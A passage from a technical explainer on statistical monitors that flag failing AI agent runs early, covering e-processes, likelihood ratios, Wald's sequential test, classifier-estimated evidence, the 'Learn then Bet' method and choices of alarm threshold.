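The multipliers have to reflect the dependence, however. Suppose that after a low score, the judge's next score is also low with probability 0.8 on successful runs and 0.9 on unsuccessful ones. Each consecutive low score after the first then multiplies the evidence by only $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$, so four in a row bring it to just 3.6. A monitor that ignored the dependence and multiplied by 2.5 each time would reach 39 and raise the alarm. But $0.2 \times 0.8^3$, or 10.2%, of successful runs start with four low scores, so its false alarm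 rate would be at least twice the 5% it was supposed to guarantee. In practice, the monitor has to estimate these probabilities from labelled runs.

The length of a run can also be evidence. If failed runs tend to last longer, a run still going after 20 steps is some evidence of failure. The simplest way to include this is to treat "the run has ended" as one more possible score, with its own probability under success and under failure. The same proof still shows that the ratio is a martingale.

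#### What the history adds

The 100 hypothetical runs from the discussion of calibration show what an e-process can gain from earlier scores. In that example, a cut-off at 0.1 flagged nine failures and ten of the 50 successes. The nine failures scored 0.1 at every step, while the ten successes each scored 0.1 only once, at different steps.

After a single score of 0.1, the likelihood ratio is $(9/50)/(1/50) = 9$, below the alarm threshold of 20. If the second score is also 0.1, the run must be one of the nine failures, because no successful run gets that score twice. The ratio becomes infinite and the monitor flags the run. If a run instead scores 0.54 and then 0.1, the ratio drops to zero, because no failed run has that history. The e-process catches the same nine failures as the cut-off, one step later, and raises no false alarms.

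### Wald's sequential test

Statisticians have used likelihood ratios in this way since Abraham Wald introduced the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. The test updates the ratio after every observation, rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio rises to an upper threshold, accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation. An upper threshold of $1/\alpha$ keeps the false rejection rate at or below $\alpha$, and a lower threshold of $\beta$ keeps the false acceptance rate at or below $\beta$.

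*Hypothesis testing with e-values* compares Wald's test with the best test of fixed sample size. The task is to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. The fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses. In 10,000 simulations, Wald's test needed an average of 138 when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased. Checking the data repeatedly can therefore halve the average number of tosses needed, as long as the threshold accounts for the repeated checks.

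The monitor in e-valuator uses only the upper threshold, because a run that never triggers an alarm continues to its end. A lower threshold might still be useful when the verifier is expensive. On failing runs, $1/M_t$ is a test martingale, so by Ville's inequality $M_t$ ever falls to 0.05 in at most 5% of them. An operator could stop running the verifier at that point, let the agent finish unmonitored, and lose at most 5 percentage points of power.

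*Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) credits Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz with proving that no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average than Wald's likelihood ratio test. This result doesn't carry over to agents, so it isn't a strong argument for using the likelihood ratio on them. Wald's test uses independent observations and can continue until the ratio reaches one of its thresholds, whereas an agent's scores are dependent and stop when the task ends.

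### Log-optimality

The argument that does carry over concerns the speed at which evidence grows. Among all e-processes, the likelihood ratio has the highest expected logarithm on failing runs, whatever the stopping time. If $M'_t$ is any other e-process and $\mathbb{E}_0$ stands for an expected value over unsuccessful runs, then

$$\mathbb{E}_0[\log M_\tau] \ge \mathbb{E}_0[\log M'_\tau]$$

for every stopping time $\tau$ that is sure to arrive. This property is called log-optimality. Koolen and Grünwald give a short proof, and there is an even shorter one:

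$$\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[\log \frac{M'_\tau}{M_\tau}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_0\!\left[\frac{M'_\tau}{M_\tau}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_1[M'_\tau] \le \log 1 = 0.$$

The first step holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. In the second step, dividing by the likelihood ratio replaces the probabilities of failing runs with those of successful ones. The last inequality holds by the definition of an e-process.

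Evidence multiplies from step to step, so its long-run growth rate depends on the average logarithm of the factors. In the two-score example, a failing run gets low and high scores equally often, so the logarithm of the evidence grows by $\frac{1}{2}\log 2.5 + \frac{1}{2}\log 0.625 = 0.223$ per step on average, which corresponds to 25% growth in the evidence. At that rate, the evidence reaches 20 in 13 or 14 steps. On a successful run, the evidence typically shrinks by about 18% per step. Its expected value still stays at 1, because a few successful runs accumulate a lot of evidence by chance while most end up with almost none.

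John Kelly found the same rule for gamblers in 1956. A gambler who bets repeatedly at favourable odds and reinvests the winnings grows their wealth fastest in the long run by maximising its expected logarithm. Maximising expected wealth instead leads to ruin. In the example, a gambler could stake everything on a low score at every step, which pays 5 times the stake or nothing. This bet is also fair on successful runs ($0.2 \times 5 = 1$), and on failing runs it multiplies expected wealth by 2.5 per step, compared with 1.56 for the likelihood ratio. But half of all failing runs start with a high score, which reduces the gambler's wealth to zero, and it stays there whatever the later scores are.

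*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) proposed judging e-values by expected growth instead of power. The e-value that maximises power at a fixed level $\alpha$ equals $1/\alpha$ when the test rejects and 0 when it does not. The paper calls such e-values "valid but useless", because evidence accumulates by multiplication and a single zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the earlier or later e-values are.

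### Why fast growth is not the same as high power

A monitor does reject or not reject, though, and its user cares about power. Sadhuka and colleagues compare log-optimality to being the most powerful test statistic, and expect the likelihood ratio to cross the threshold sooner than other e-processes. This is a reasonable expectation for long runs, but it is not a theorem about runs of a given length. The two-score example contains counterexamples. The table compares three alarm rules by the share of successful and unsuccessful runs that each one flags, for independent scores and runs of 5, 10 or 20 steps:

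| Alarm rule | 5 steps (successful / unsuccessful) | 10 steps (successful / unsuccessful) | 20 steps (successful / unsuccessful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio reaches 20 | 0.7% / 18.8% | 1.5% / 44.6% | 2.9% / 80.1% |
| All-in bet on low scores reaches 20 | 4.0% / 25.0% | 4.0% / 25.0% | 4.0% / 25.0% |
| Fifth low score | 0.03% / 3.1% | 3.3% / 62.3% | 37.0% / 99.4% |

The all-in bet reaches 25 if the first two scores are both low, and otherwise falls to zero. In runs of five steps, it catches more failures than the likelihood ratio and keeps the false alarm rate below 5%. In runs of ten steps, raising an alarm at the fifth low score catches more failures than either. The likelihood ratio's conservative threshold explains only part of that gap. If runs never exceed ten steps, the threshold can drop from 20 to about 9.8 without breaking the 5% limit, but this raises the likelihood ratio's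 power to only 56%, compared with 62% for counting low scores.

Power depends only on whether the evidence reaches the threshold. A failing run that ends at 19 counts as missed, just like one that ends at 0, and reaching 400 is no better than reaching 20. The logarithm of the evidence differs across all of these outcomes. It is negative infinity at 0, and it increases as much from 20 to 400 as from 1 to 20. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026), a paper on trials with a limited number of patients, notes that growth-optimal bets never reduce the evidence to zero, which suits a gambler who wants to keep betting indefinitely. Near a known deadline, it is better to take more risk.

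The counting rule works only because the deadline is known. If successful runs last 20 steps, it flags 37% of them, while the likelihood ratio flags under 5% of successful runs at any length.

Another advantage of the likelihood ratio, which the power figures don't show, is that an alarm at 20 always flags unsuccessful runs at a rate at least 20 times that of successful ones. For the all-in bet, the factor is only about 6. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) shows that the likelihood ratio's power at a threshold $b$ equals $b$ times its false alarm rate, plus the expected amount by which the evidence overshoots the threshold on successful runs, counting runs without an alarm as zero. In runs of ten steps, the power at a threshold of 20 is therefore $20 \times 0.0154 + 0.14 \approx 0.45$.

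Growth and power are closely related again as $\alpha$ approaches 0. If each e-process grows at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach $1/\alpha$ is roughly $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by that rate, so the fastest-growing one gets there first once $\alpha$ is small enough. Ram and Ramdas also show the converse connection, that a family of tests that are optimal in this limit can be combined into a log-optimal e-process. An agent monitor is far from this limit. It typically uses an $\alpha$ of 5% or more, and its evidence resets to 1 at the start of every run, so growth cannot compound across tasks.

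Being an e-process does little to ensure that a method detects failures well. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* proves that every rule with a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ is equivalent to some e-process with an alarm at $1/\alpha$. That process equals 0 until the rule raises its alarm and $1/\alpha$ from then on. This includes a cut-off on the verifier's raw score, if it is set low enough to keep the false alarm rate within $\alpha$. The choice of likelihood ratio distinguishes e-valuator from other such rules, and experiments are needed to determine whether that choice catches more failures in runs of realistic length.

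### When the alarm is just a cut-off on the score

For an ideal verifier, the e-process and a simple cut-off turn out to be the same monitor. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of runs that succeed and $\pi_0 = 1 - \pi_1$ the share that fail. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio equals the current odds of failure divided by the odds at the start:

$$M_t = \frac{P(Y = 0 \mid S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{P(Y = 1 \mid S_1, \ldots, S_t)} \cdot \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}.$$

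Now suppose the score is the true probability of success given the history, $S_t = P(Y = 1 \mid H_t)$. The earlier scores then add nothing to the latest one, and the first fraction is just $(1 - S_t)/S_t$. The alarm condition $M_t \ge 1/\alpha$ becomes

$$\frac{1 - S_t}{S_t} \ge \frac{\pi_0}{\pi_1 \alpha}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad S_t \le \frac{\pi_1 \alpha}{\pi_1 \alpha + \pi_0}.$$

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so the e-process raises its alarm exactly when the score falls to that level. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-offs are:

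| Share of runs that succeed | Simple cut-off $\alpha \cdot \pi_1$ | Cut-off equivalent to the e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.045 | 0.31 |

The simple cut-off is safe for an ideal score but stricter than necessary, and much stricter when most runs succeed. It allows for the monitor flagging every run, which cannot happen if at most 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm.

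The table also shows why using $\alpha$ as the cut-off gives uneven results. At $\alpha = 0.05$, that rule matches the e-process only if about 51% of runs succeed. A cut-off of 0.05 is too high for the guarantee when the agent is weaker, but when the agent is stronger it is needlessly low and the monitor misses failures it could have caught.

A cut-off of 0.31 means stopping runs that still have nearly a one-in-three chance of success. In the worked example, the evidence of 24.4 at step five leaves a 6% chance of success if 60% of all runs succeed, and a 27% chance if 90% do. The 5% limit on false alarms holds in both cases. An operator who also wants each alarm to be very likely right has to set a stricter threshold for a strong agent.

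With an ideal score, the e-process is equivalent to a correctly placed threshold. It can do better than that only because real verifiers are flawed. Their latest score may be badly calibrated or may omit information that earlier scores contained.

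## Estimating the evidence from labelled trajectories

For a real verifier, the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio are unknown and hard to estimate separately. After ten steps, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are functions of ten dependent scores, and a few hundred labelled runs cover very few of the possible score sequences. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore estimate only the ratio, using an ordinary classifier. However, an estimated ratio is generally not an e-process, so Ville's inequality no longer bounds the false alarm rate.

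### From a classifier to a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, as shown earlier, is the current odds of failure times the base odds of success. A classifier that predicts success from the scores so far estimates the first factor, and counting the successful runs gives the second. The method needs only the scores of each past run and one label for its final output, so nobody has to label individual steps. It works as follows:

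1. Split the calibration set at random into two halves. The first half is for estimating the ratio and the second for setting the alarm threshold.
2. Compute the share of successful runs in the first half, $\hat\pi_1$.
3. For each step $t$, take the runs in the first half that lasted at least $t$ steps, and train a classifier $\hat g_t$ to predict the probability of success from $S_1, \ldots, S_t$.
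4. Convert the classifier's output into evidence:

$$\hat M_t = \frac{1 - \hat g_t(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{\hat g_t(S_1, \ldots, S_t)} \cdot \frac{\hat\pi_1}{1 - \hat\pi_1}.$$

5. Stop training at $T_{\max}$, the last step at which the first half still has runs with both outcomes. Use the estimator from that step for all later steps.

Suppose the first half contains 100 runs, of which 60 succeeded. At step 5 of a new run, the classifier gives a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure are $0.8/0.2 = 4$ and the base odds of success are $60/40 = 1.5$, so the evidence is their product, $4 \times 1.5 = 6$.

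Sadhuka and colleagues used logistic regression, which makes the logarithm of the evidence a weighted sum of the scores:

$$\log \hat M_t = w_0 + w_1 S_1 + \cdots + w_t S_t.$$

This form is exact for the example with independent low and high scores, where every low score adds the same amount. It is wrong when the meaning of one score depends on another. In the earlier example of 100 runs, every run with one score of 0.1 in the first two steps succeeded, and every run with two failed. The true ratios for these histories are zero and infinity, but the best-fitting logistic regression after two steps assigns them evidence of 3.0 and 11, because it can only learn that low scores are bad and that two are worse than one. A more flexible classifier could learn the pattern but would need more data. When Sadhuka and colleagues tried a support vector machine instead on MATH, a dataset of mathematics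 problems, the results barely changed.

Late steps have less data because fewer runs reach them. If 36 of the 100 runs reach step 20, the classifier for that step fits 21 weights to 36 labels. The software's default settings penalise large weights, which makes the fit more stable but also makes the evidence respond less to the scores. Sadhuka and colleagues found that with only 100 labelled trajectories in total, the ratios became noisier, and power and false alarm rates varied more between random splits.

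Reusing the last estimator is a stopgap because it takes exactly $T_{\max}$ scores. On a longer run, the later scores must either be left out or replace earlier ones, and either way the result is not the likelihood ratio of the full sequence.

### How run length becomes evidence

The classifier for step $t$ learns only from runs that reached step $t$, but the base rate $\hat\pi_1$ comes from all runs. This mismatch has a consequence that can be derived from the formula. Write $s$ for the scores up to step $t$ and $T$ for the length of the run. With unlimited data, the classifier learns the probability of success given both $s$ and $T \ge t$. By Bayes' rule,

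$$P(Y = y \mid s, T \ge t) \propto \pi_y \cdot P(T \ge t \mid Y = y) \cdot p_y(s \mid T \ge t).$$

Taking the ratio for $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ and multiplying by $\pi_1/\pi_0$ cancels the base rates and leaves

$$M_t = \frac{P(T \ge t \mid Y = 0)}{P(T \ge t \mid Y = 1)} \cdot \frac{p_0(s \mid T \ge t)}{p_1(s \mid T \ge t)}.$$

The first factor is the evidence from the run still going at step $t$, and the second is the evidence from the scores. If the base rate were estimated only from runs that reached step $t$, the first factor would disappear.

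In the example, suppose 12 of the 60 successes and 24 of the 40 failures reach step 20. If the scores contain no information, the classifier gives each of these 36 runs a one-in-three chance of success. The odds of failure are then 2, and multiplying by 1.5 gives evidence of 3. This is the ratio of the two survival rates, $0.6/0.2$, so the evidence against these runs comes only from their length.

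That is usually an advantage, but it makes the monitor depend on how long successful runs were in the calibration set. If new tasks need more steps, good runs will look worse than they are, even if the verifier scores them correctly.

Counting length in this way does not by itself break the guarantee. It is like a gambler betting at each step that the run will continue, because failing runs tend to continue. When the run ends, the gambler loses that bet, and the wealth should drop to zero. With this drop included, the process is a test supermartingale if the ratios are exact. E-valuator leaves out the drop, but an alarm can only occur while the run is still producing scores, so omitting it changes no alarms and Ville's inequality still holds.

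The value at the end of a run may not be an e-value. Suppose the scores are uninformative, successful runs last one or two steps with equal probability, and failed runs always last two. Then $M_1 = 1$ and $M_2 = 2$, so the last value on a successful run averages 1.5, which is too high for an e-value. A rule that lowers the threshold for the final step, as one baseline in the e-valuator experiments does, is therefore not safe with these ratios, even if they are exact. Treating the end of the run as one more score, as described earlier, would fix this.

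### Why an estimated ratio is not an e-process

If the monitor uses a wrong distribution $q$ in place of $p_0$ in the numerator but has the correct $p_1$, the expected value of $q/p_1$ on successful runs is still 1, because $p_1$ cancels as it does for the exact ratio. The bets remain fair, and the monitor only loses power. If the denominator is wrong, it no longer cancels, and the expected value may be above or below 1.

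In the two-score example, suppose the monitor has estimated the probability of a low score on successful runs as 0.15 instead of 0.2. A low score now multiplies the evidence by $0.5/0.15 = 3.33$ and a high one by $0.5/0.85 = 0.59$. On a successful run, the expected multiplier is

$$0.2 \times 3.33 + 0.8 \times 0.59 \approx 1.14,$$

so the expected evidence grows by 14% per step when it should not grow at all. With an alarm at 20, the monitor flags 8.7% of successful runs within 20 steps, compared with 2.9% for the exact ratio, and breaks its 5% limit. Such an error is not unusual. In a sample of 60 independent scores from successful runs, the estimated share of low scores is 0.15 or less about one time in five.

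A classifier estimates the whole ratio, so its errors cannot be confined to the half where they would be harmless. E-valuator also fits a separate classifier for every step, and their outputs need not form a series of fair bets. For example, the evidence can rise from step 7 to step 8 merely because the two fits differ, and each such rise adds another chance of a false alarm.

An operator can check for the problem by averaging the evidence at a fixed step over successful runs that the classifiers have not seen, counting runs that have already finished as zero. The average should be at most about 1. The check is weak, though, because even for an exact ratio the average depends heavily on a few runs with very high evidence, and a sample of a hundred runs may contain none of them.

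#### Dividing by an estimated average

An estimate that is correct on average can still produce unfair bets. *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing* (Forré and Brenner, 2026) studies this problem for particle physics, where researchers can simulate data under each hypothesis but cannot write down the probabilities. Any non-negative function $h$ of the data becomes an e-value when divided by its true average under the null hypothesis. If that average is estimated from a sample, the result is generally not an e-value.

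Suppose $h$ is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so its true average is 2. Dividing $h$ by that average gives an expected result of 1, but dividing it by a single independently sampled value gives $2 \times \frac{1}{2}(1 + \frac{1}{3}) = 1.33$. The result is too high because underestimating the average raises it more than overestimating lowers it. A larger sample reduces the excess but doesn't eliminate it.

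Their solution is to include the tested value in the average. With $K$ sampled values $h_1, \ldots, h_K$, they use

$$\frac{h}{\frac{1}{K+1}(h + h_1 + \cdots + h_K)}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, all $K + 1$ values come from the same distribution, so each has the same expected share of their sum. The shares add up to 1, so each expected share is $1/(K+1)$ and the expected value of the ratio is exactly 1, however bad $h$ is. In the example, the possible results are 1, 1, 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1. The drawback is that the ratio can never exceed $K + 1$.

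Forré and Brenner assume that observations are independent and draw fresh samples for each new one, which is practical with a simulator. An agent's scores, however, depend on its earlier scores. To make a fair bet on the next score, a monitor would need successful past runs with the same score history, and a calibration set rarely contains even one. Applying the correction to whole trajectories gives a valid e-value at any step fixed in advance, but the values at successive steps need not form an e-process.

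Sadhuka and colleagues accept that their estimated ratio is not an e-process. They warn in their software documentation that a threshold based on Ville's inequality controls false alarms only for exact ratios, and in their experiments the false alarm rate with such a threshold exceeded the target on some datasets. By default, they use a PAC threshold set from the second half of the calibration set. This threshold does not require the evidence to be an e-process. Other methods keep the fair bets and change what the monitor bets on.

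### Universal inference

Sadhuka and colleagues suggest universal inference as one way to avoid a denominator that is too small. They assume that the scores within a run are independent and follow the same distribution. The operator specifies a set of distributions that successful runs might follow, and the denominator is the highest probability that any of them gives to the current run's scores. If the set contains the true distribution, this is at least as large as the true denominator, so the evidence never exceeds that of a fair bet. The numerator can use any estimate, as long as the probability it gives each score is fixed before that score is seen.

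The earlier run, with scores of low, low, high, low and low, had evidence of 24.4 when calculated with the exact probabilities. If the operator knows only that a successful run gets a low score with a probability of at most 0.25, the highest probability of this sequence under success is $0.25^4 \times 0.75 \approx 0.0029$. Its probability under failure is $0.5^5 \approx 0.031$, so the evidence falls to 10.7, below the alarm threshold of 20.

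The method still needs calibration data to set the limit of 0.25. Without any limit, the best explanation under success would be a low-score probability of 0.8, and the evidence would be only 0.38. An operator could use an upper confidence limit from labelled successful runs, but the chance that this limit is wrong adds to the false alarm rate.

Assuming independence is the larger obstacle, because a verifier's scores within a run depend on one another. Universal inference protects against errors in the distribution of single scores but not against dependence between them, so it would exceed its limit in the earlier example with dependent scores.

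### Bets on a bounded signal

A bet can also be fair without a full probability distribution. If a signal stays between −1 and 1, it is enough to know that its average, given the past, is not above zero. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, use this to decide when a reasoning model should stop. They divide the model's reasoning into chunks and make it give a provisional answer after each one. Their main signal is stability, which measures how many chunks in a row have led to the same answer, up to a maximum of eight. The evidence for stopping is

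$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} (1 + \lambda_i \phi_i),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the amount by which the smoothed signal exceeds its own slow-moving average, and $\lambda_i$ is a stake between 0 and ½, chosen from the earlier values. If $\phi_i$ is not positive on average given the past, no choice of stakes makes the evidence grow on average. When the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$, the model stops and returns its current answer. A second process bets on falling stability and gives up on the problem.

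The method needs no labelled runs, and it saved computation in tests with three models on four mathematics benchmarks. Full-length reasoning reached 72.6% accuracy. Using up to half as many tokens, the method reached 57.4% when both kinds of stop were allowed, compared with 44.1% for the best version of a competing method, which calibrated its thresholds on 50 labelled problems. When the methods could stop only to return an answer, the gap was much smaller, 56.7% against 54.5%.

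However, the guarantee applies to the signal, not to whether the answer is correct. The method stopped early with a wrong answer in 36.3% of the runs that would otherwise have ended with a correct one at $\alpha = 0.1$, and in 19.2% at $\alpha = 0.01$. These error rates don't contradict the theorem, because the null hypothesis of no upward drift is often false in these runs. Stability rises whenever the model repeats an answer, right or wrong.

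Lee and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that allows for drift, equal to $\alpha$ times a constant $c$, where $c$ is an upper limit on the expected evidence at the end of the run. They measured values of $c$ between 158 and 1,118, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound is far above 1 and therefore uninformative. Even with the smallest value, a 5% bound would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.0003. They recommend a calibration step wherever the error rate of the answers matters. An agent monitor would need one too, because only labelled runs can show how a signal behaves when the agent succeeds.

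### Learn then Bet

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, use labelled runs to find a signal that behaves differently on successes and failures, and then bet on it. The signal is a set of readable rules about the transcript, which either fire or do not at each step, rather than the output of a verifier. One rule fires if the agent has repeated failed actions at least eight times in the last 50 steps. Another fires if the agent had made fewer than three edits by eight steps ago. The rules combine simple conditions from a pool of 5,356, which the researchers built from a language model's suggestions. A search algorithm looks for a combination that fires on a small share of steps in successful runs and a large share in failed ones.

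Let $X_s$ be 1 if any rule fires at step $s$ and 0 otherwise. With a reference rate $p$ and a stake $\lambda > 0$, the evidence is

$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\lambda}}.$$

Each factor has an expected value of 1 if the rules fire with probability $p$, and below 1 if they fire less often. With $p = 0.2$ and $\lambda = \log 4$, the two possible factors are 2.5 and 0.625, the same as in the example with low and high scores. Any yes-or-no signal can replace the rules, including whether the verifier's score is below 0.3.

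The bet doesn't require the steps to be independent. At each step of a successful run, the rules have some probability of firing, given everything before that step. If these probabilities average at most $p$ up to every step at which an alarm is possible, the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. If this condition fails in a share $\epsilon$ of successful runs, the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha + \epsilon$.

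#### What the guarantee assumes

The operator doesn't know how often the rules will fire on future successful runs, so they must estimate $p$ from the training data. Chen and colleagues use the same runs to learn the rules and to set $p$. This could make the rules look better than they are, so their theorem relies on two main assumptions.

The first requirement is exchangeability within each outcome. The past successful runs, the next successful run and further unseen ones must be statistically interchangeable, and the same must hold for failures. Runs may depend on one another, but they must not change systematically between training and use. The second requirement is stability. Replacing some training runs with others, or leaving one out, must usually have little effect on how often the learned rules are expected to fire. The researchers must also fix the set of possible conditions before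 they see the training data.

The resulting bound holds with a chosen confidence over the draw of the training runs. It is the sum of a term for the learning error and a term for the bet, and lowering $\alpha$ reduces only the second. In an example from the paper, the learning term is 2%, so $\alpha = 0.01$ gives a total bound of 3%.

#### The experiment on coding tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with a coding agent based on the small model Ministral 3 8B. They learned the rules from 180 runs and evaluated them on the other 120, 22 of which succeeded. The alarm threshold was 100, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.01$, and alarms were possible from step 50.

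| | No monitor | Learn then Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs stopped | 0 of 98 | 29 of 98 (29.59%) |
| Successful runs stopped | 0 of 22 | 3 of 22 (13.64%) |
| Share of unstopped runs that were correct | 22 of 120 (18.33%) | 19 of 88 (21.59%) |
| Tokens saved | – | 34.46% |

The monitor improved the precision of the remaining output, but the agent solved 19 tasks instead of 22. Checking the rules uses almost no tokens, so by the cost formula of Liang and colleagues, the tokens per solved task fall by about a quarter, to $0.655/0.864 \approx 0.76$ of their previous level.

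The false alarm rate of 13.64% is well above the 1% that a reader might expect from $\alpha$. It is also very uncertain because it comes from only 22 successful runs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 35%. On the training runs, the monitor stopped only 1 of 34 successes. The theorem gives a weak guarantee for a sample this small. With 34 successful training runs and an allowed exception rate of 10%, the learning part of the bound is about 25% at 90% confidence, so the total bound is at least that high even if the rules are perfectly stable.

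Evidence also accumulates slowly. In 31 of the 34 successful training runs, the share of steps so far on which the rules fired never exceeded 68%, counting from step 50 onwards. In 59 of the 146 failed runs, that share never fell below 88%. The researchers set $p$ to 0.78, the midpoint of these two values. A step on which the rules fire therefore multiplies the evidence by only 1.07, while a step on which they don't multiplies it by 0.77 and undoes about four firings. Even if the rules fire at every step, the evidence doesn't pass 100 until step 73.

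That happened in two of the runs that Chen and colleagues describe in detail. In one, the agent kept attempting the same edit although the file did not contain the text it was trying to replace, and the run would have failed. In the other, the agent had already changed the relevant setting and was looking through the documentation, and the run would have succeeded. The rules had fired at every step of both runs, so the monitor stopped both at step 73 with the same evidence value, 102.57.

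## Setting the alarm threshold: the universal bound and thresholds fitted to data

The alarm level $1/\alpha$ is called the universal threshold because it works for every e-process, but on short runs it can be too high for the evidence to reach. In the example with low and high scores, a low score multiplies the evidence by 2.5, so the evidence in a three-step run can reach at most $2.5^3 \approx 15.6$, after three low scores. The universal threshold for a false alarm rate of at most 5% is $1/0.05 = 20$, so the monitor cannot catch any failures in these runs.

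A threshold of 6.25 would also have met the false-alarm limit. Within three steps, the evidence reaches 6.25 only if the first two scores are both low. This happens in $0.2^2 = 4\%$ of successful runs and $0.5^2 = 25\%$ of unsuccessful ones, so the monitor would catch a quarter of the failures.

Agent runs can be this short. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Sadhuka and colleagues report an average of 2.4 steps per run on a set of medical questions. On those questions, the universal threshold flagged only 4.5% of successful runs at an $\alpha$ of 50%.

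### Where the unused allowance goes

Ville's inequality says that the false alarm rate at a threshold $b$ is at most $1/b$. The exact Ville identity of de la Peña and colleagues turns this into an equation. Suppose the evidence is a test supermartingale, and the monitor checks it for at most $N$ steps. If $p$ is the false alarm rate, then

$$1 = b\,p + V + D + R.$$

The equation accounts for the dollar with which the gambler starts. On a successful run, a gambler who quits at the alarm or after step $N$ expects to hold one dollar, minus any expected loss from bets that were worse than fair. The terms are:

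- $b\,p$, the threshold times the share of successful runs that reach it.
- $V$, the overshoot, which is the expected amount by which the evidence jumps past the threshold (zero for runs without an alarm).
- $D$, the expected loss from unfair bets before the alarm. It is zero for an exact likelihood ratio. In *Learn then Bet*, it is positive if the rules fire less often than the reference rate.
- $R$, the residual, which is the expected evidence left on runs that never reach the threshold (zero for runs with an alarm).

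At the universal threshold, the false alarm rate therefore falls short of $\alpha$ by $\alpha(V + D + R)$. For the two-score example with $\alpha = 5\%$, the allowance divides as follows, in percentage points:

| Length of runs | False alarm rate | Lost to overshoot | Lost to residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 10 steps | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 20 steps | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

On short runs, almost all the slack is residual, because the evidence has not had time to reach 20 or to fade. For a likelihood ratio, $b\,p + V$ is the power, as noted earlier, so the residual is the missed detection rate. At ten steps, about 55% of failures are missed ($2.8/5$).

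Sadhuka and colleagues expected the universal threshold and their fitted one to converge as runs get longer. The identity supports this only in part, because the residual vanishes with time but the overshoot does not. Alarms after step $N$ can come only from the evidence in the residual, so the false alarm rate over runs of any length is at most $p + R/b$. In the example, the calculation for 20 steps therefore shows that a threshold of 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 3.9% for runs of any length.

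An operator who knows the distributions can use the same bound to find a lower threshold that remains valid for runs of any length. In one example from de la Peña and colleagues, a test on exponentially distributed data, a threshold of 20 has a false alarm rate of 4%. Lowering the threshold to 16 raises that rate to the permitted 5% and reduces the average number of observations before a correct alarm from 120.9 to 112.5.

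### What a fixed horizon buys and gives up

The operator can lower the threshold further by committing to a maximum number of steps, called the horizon. De la Peña and colleagues test a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time, with at most 150 tosses. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 13.15 raises the false alarm rate from 3.0% to 5.0% and the power from 64% to 71%. If the biased coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, 50 tosses are enough to detect it almost every time, and a lower threshold adds almost no power.

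The guarantee then holds only up to the horizon. In the two-score example, a threshold of 6.25 has a false alarm rate of 4% over three steps, but 5.3% over four and 8.1% over ten. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) states that, in general, a threshold calibrated for $N$ steps does not justify monitoring for longer, because the chance of crossing a fixed threshold can only grow with more steps.

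Committing to a horizon lowers the threshold less as the horizon gets longer. De la Peña and colleagues simulated a test of whether the order of the data matters, again with a 5% limit. For a horizon of 200 observations, they estimated that the threshold could drop to 11.2, compared with 18.7 for one valid at any length. For a horizon of 2,000, the two were almost equal, at 17.7 and 17.8.

A lower threshold also makes each alarm weaker evidence. If 60% of all runs succeed, an alarm at an exact likelihood ratio of 20 leaves at most a 7% chance that the run would have succeeded. At a ratio of 6.25, that limit rises to 19%.

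### A random threshold at the last step

A monitor can use some of the residual without knowing the distributions. In *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, Ramdas and Manole (2023) keep the universal threshold during the run and add one random check at the end. If the run ends without an alarm, the monitor draws a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags the run if the final evidence is at least $U/\alpha$.

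To see that this is safe, let $\tau$ be the step at which the evidence first reaches $1/\alpha$, or the last step if it never does. The monitor flags the run exactly when $U \le \alpha M_\tau$, which has probability $\min(\alpha M_\tau, 1)$ once $M_\tau$ is known. On successful runs,

$$P(\text{flag} \mid Y = 1) = \mathbb{E}_1[\min(\alpha M_\tau, 1)] \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_1[M_\tau] \le \alpha.$$

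In the three-step example, the evidence never exceeds 20, so the false alarm rate is exactly 5%. The evidence on unsuccessful runs averages $1.5625^3 \approx 3.8$, so the power is $0.05 \times 3.8 \approx 19\%$. This is much better than zero but lower than the 25% from a fixed threshold of 6.25. Setting that threshold, however, requires knowing how long runs can last.

The random check is awkward for a monitor because two runs with identical scores can get different verdicts. A run with three low scores has a 78% chance of being flagged, and a run with three high scores still has a 1.2% chance, although its scores are evidence of success. The check also comes too late to save any computation, so it is useful only for withholding an output or sending it to a person.

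The operator cannot run the random check early and then keep monitoring. If the monitor compared the evidence with $U/\alpha$ after every step, the false alarm rate in the three-step example would be 7.7%. The method also needs a true e-process, and the last value of an estimated ratio often isn't an e-value. The May 2026 revision of e-valuator uses the random check only as a baseline.

### Reading a threshold off successful runs

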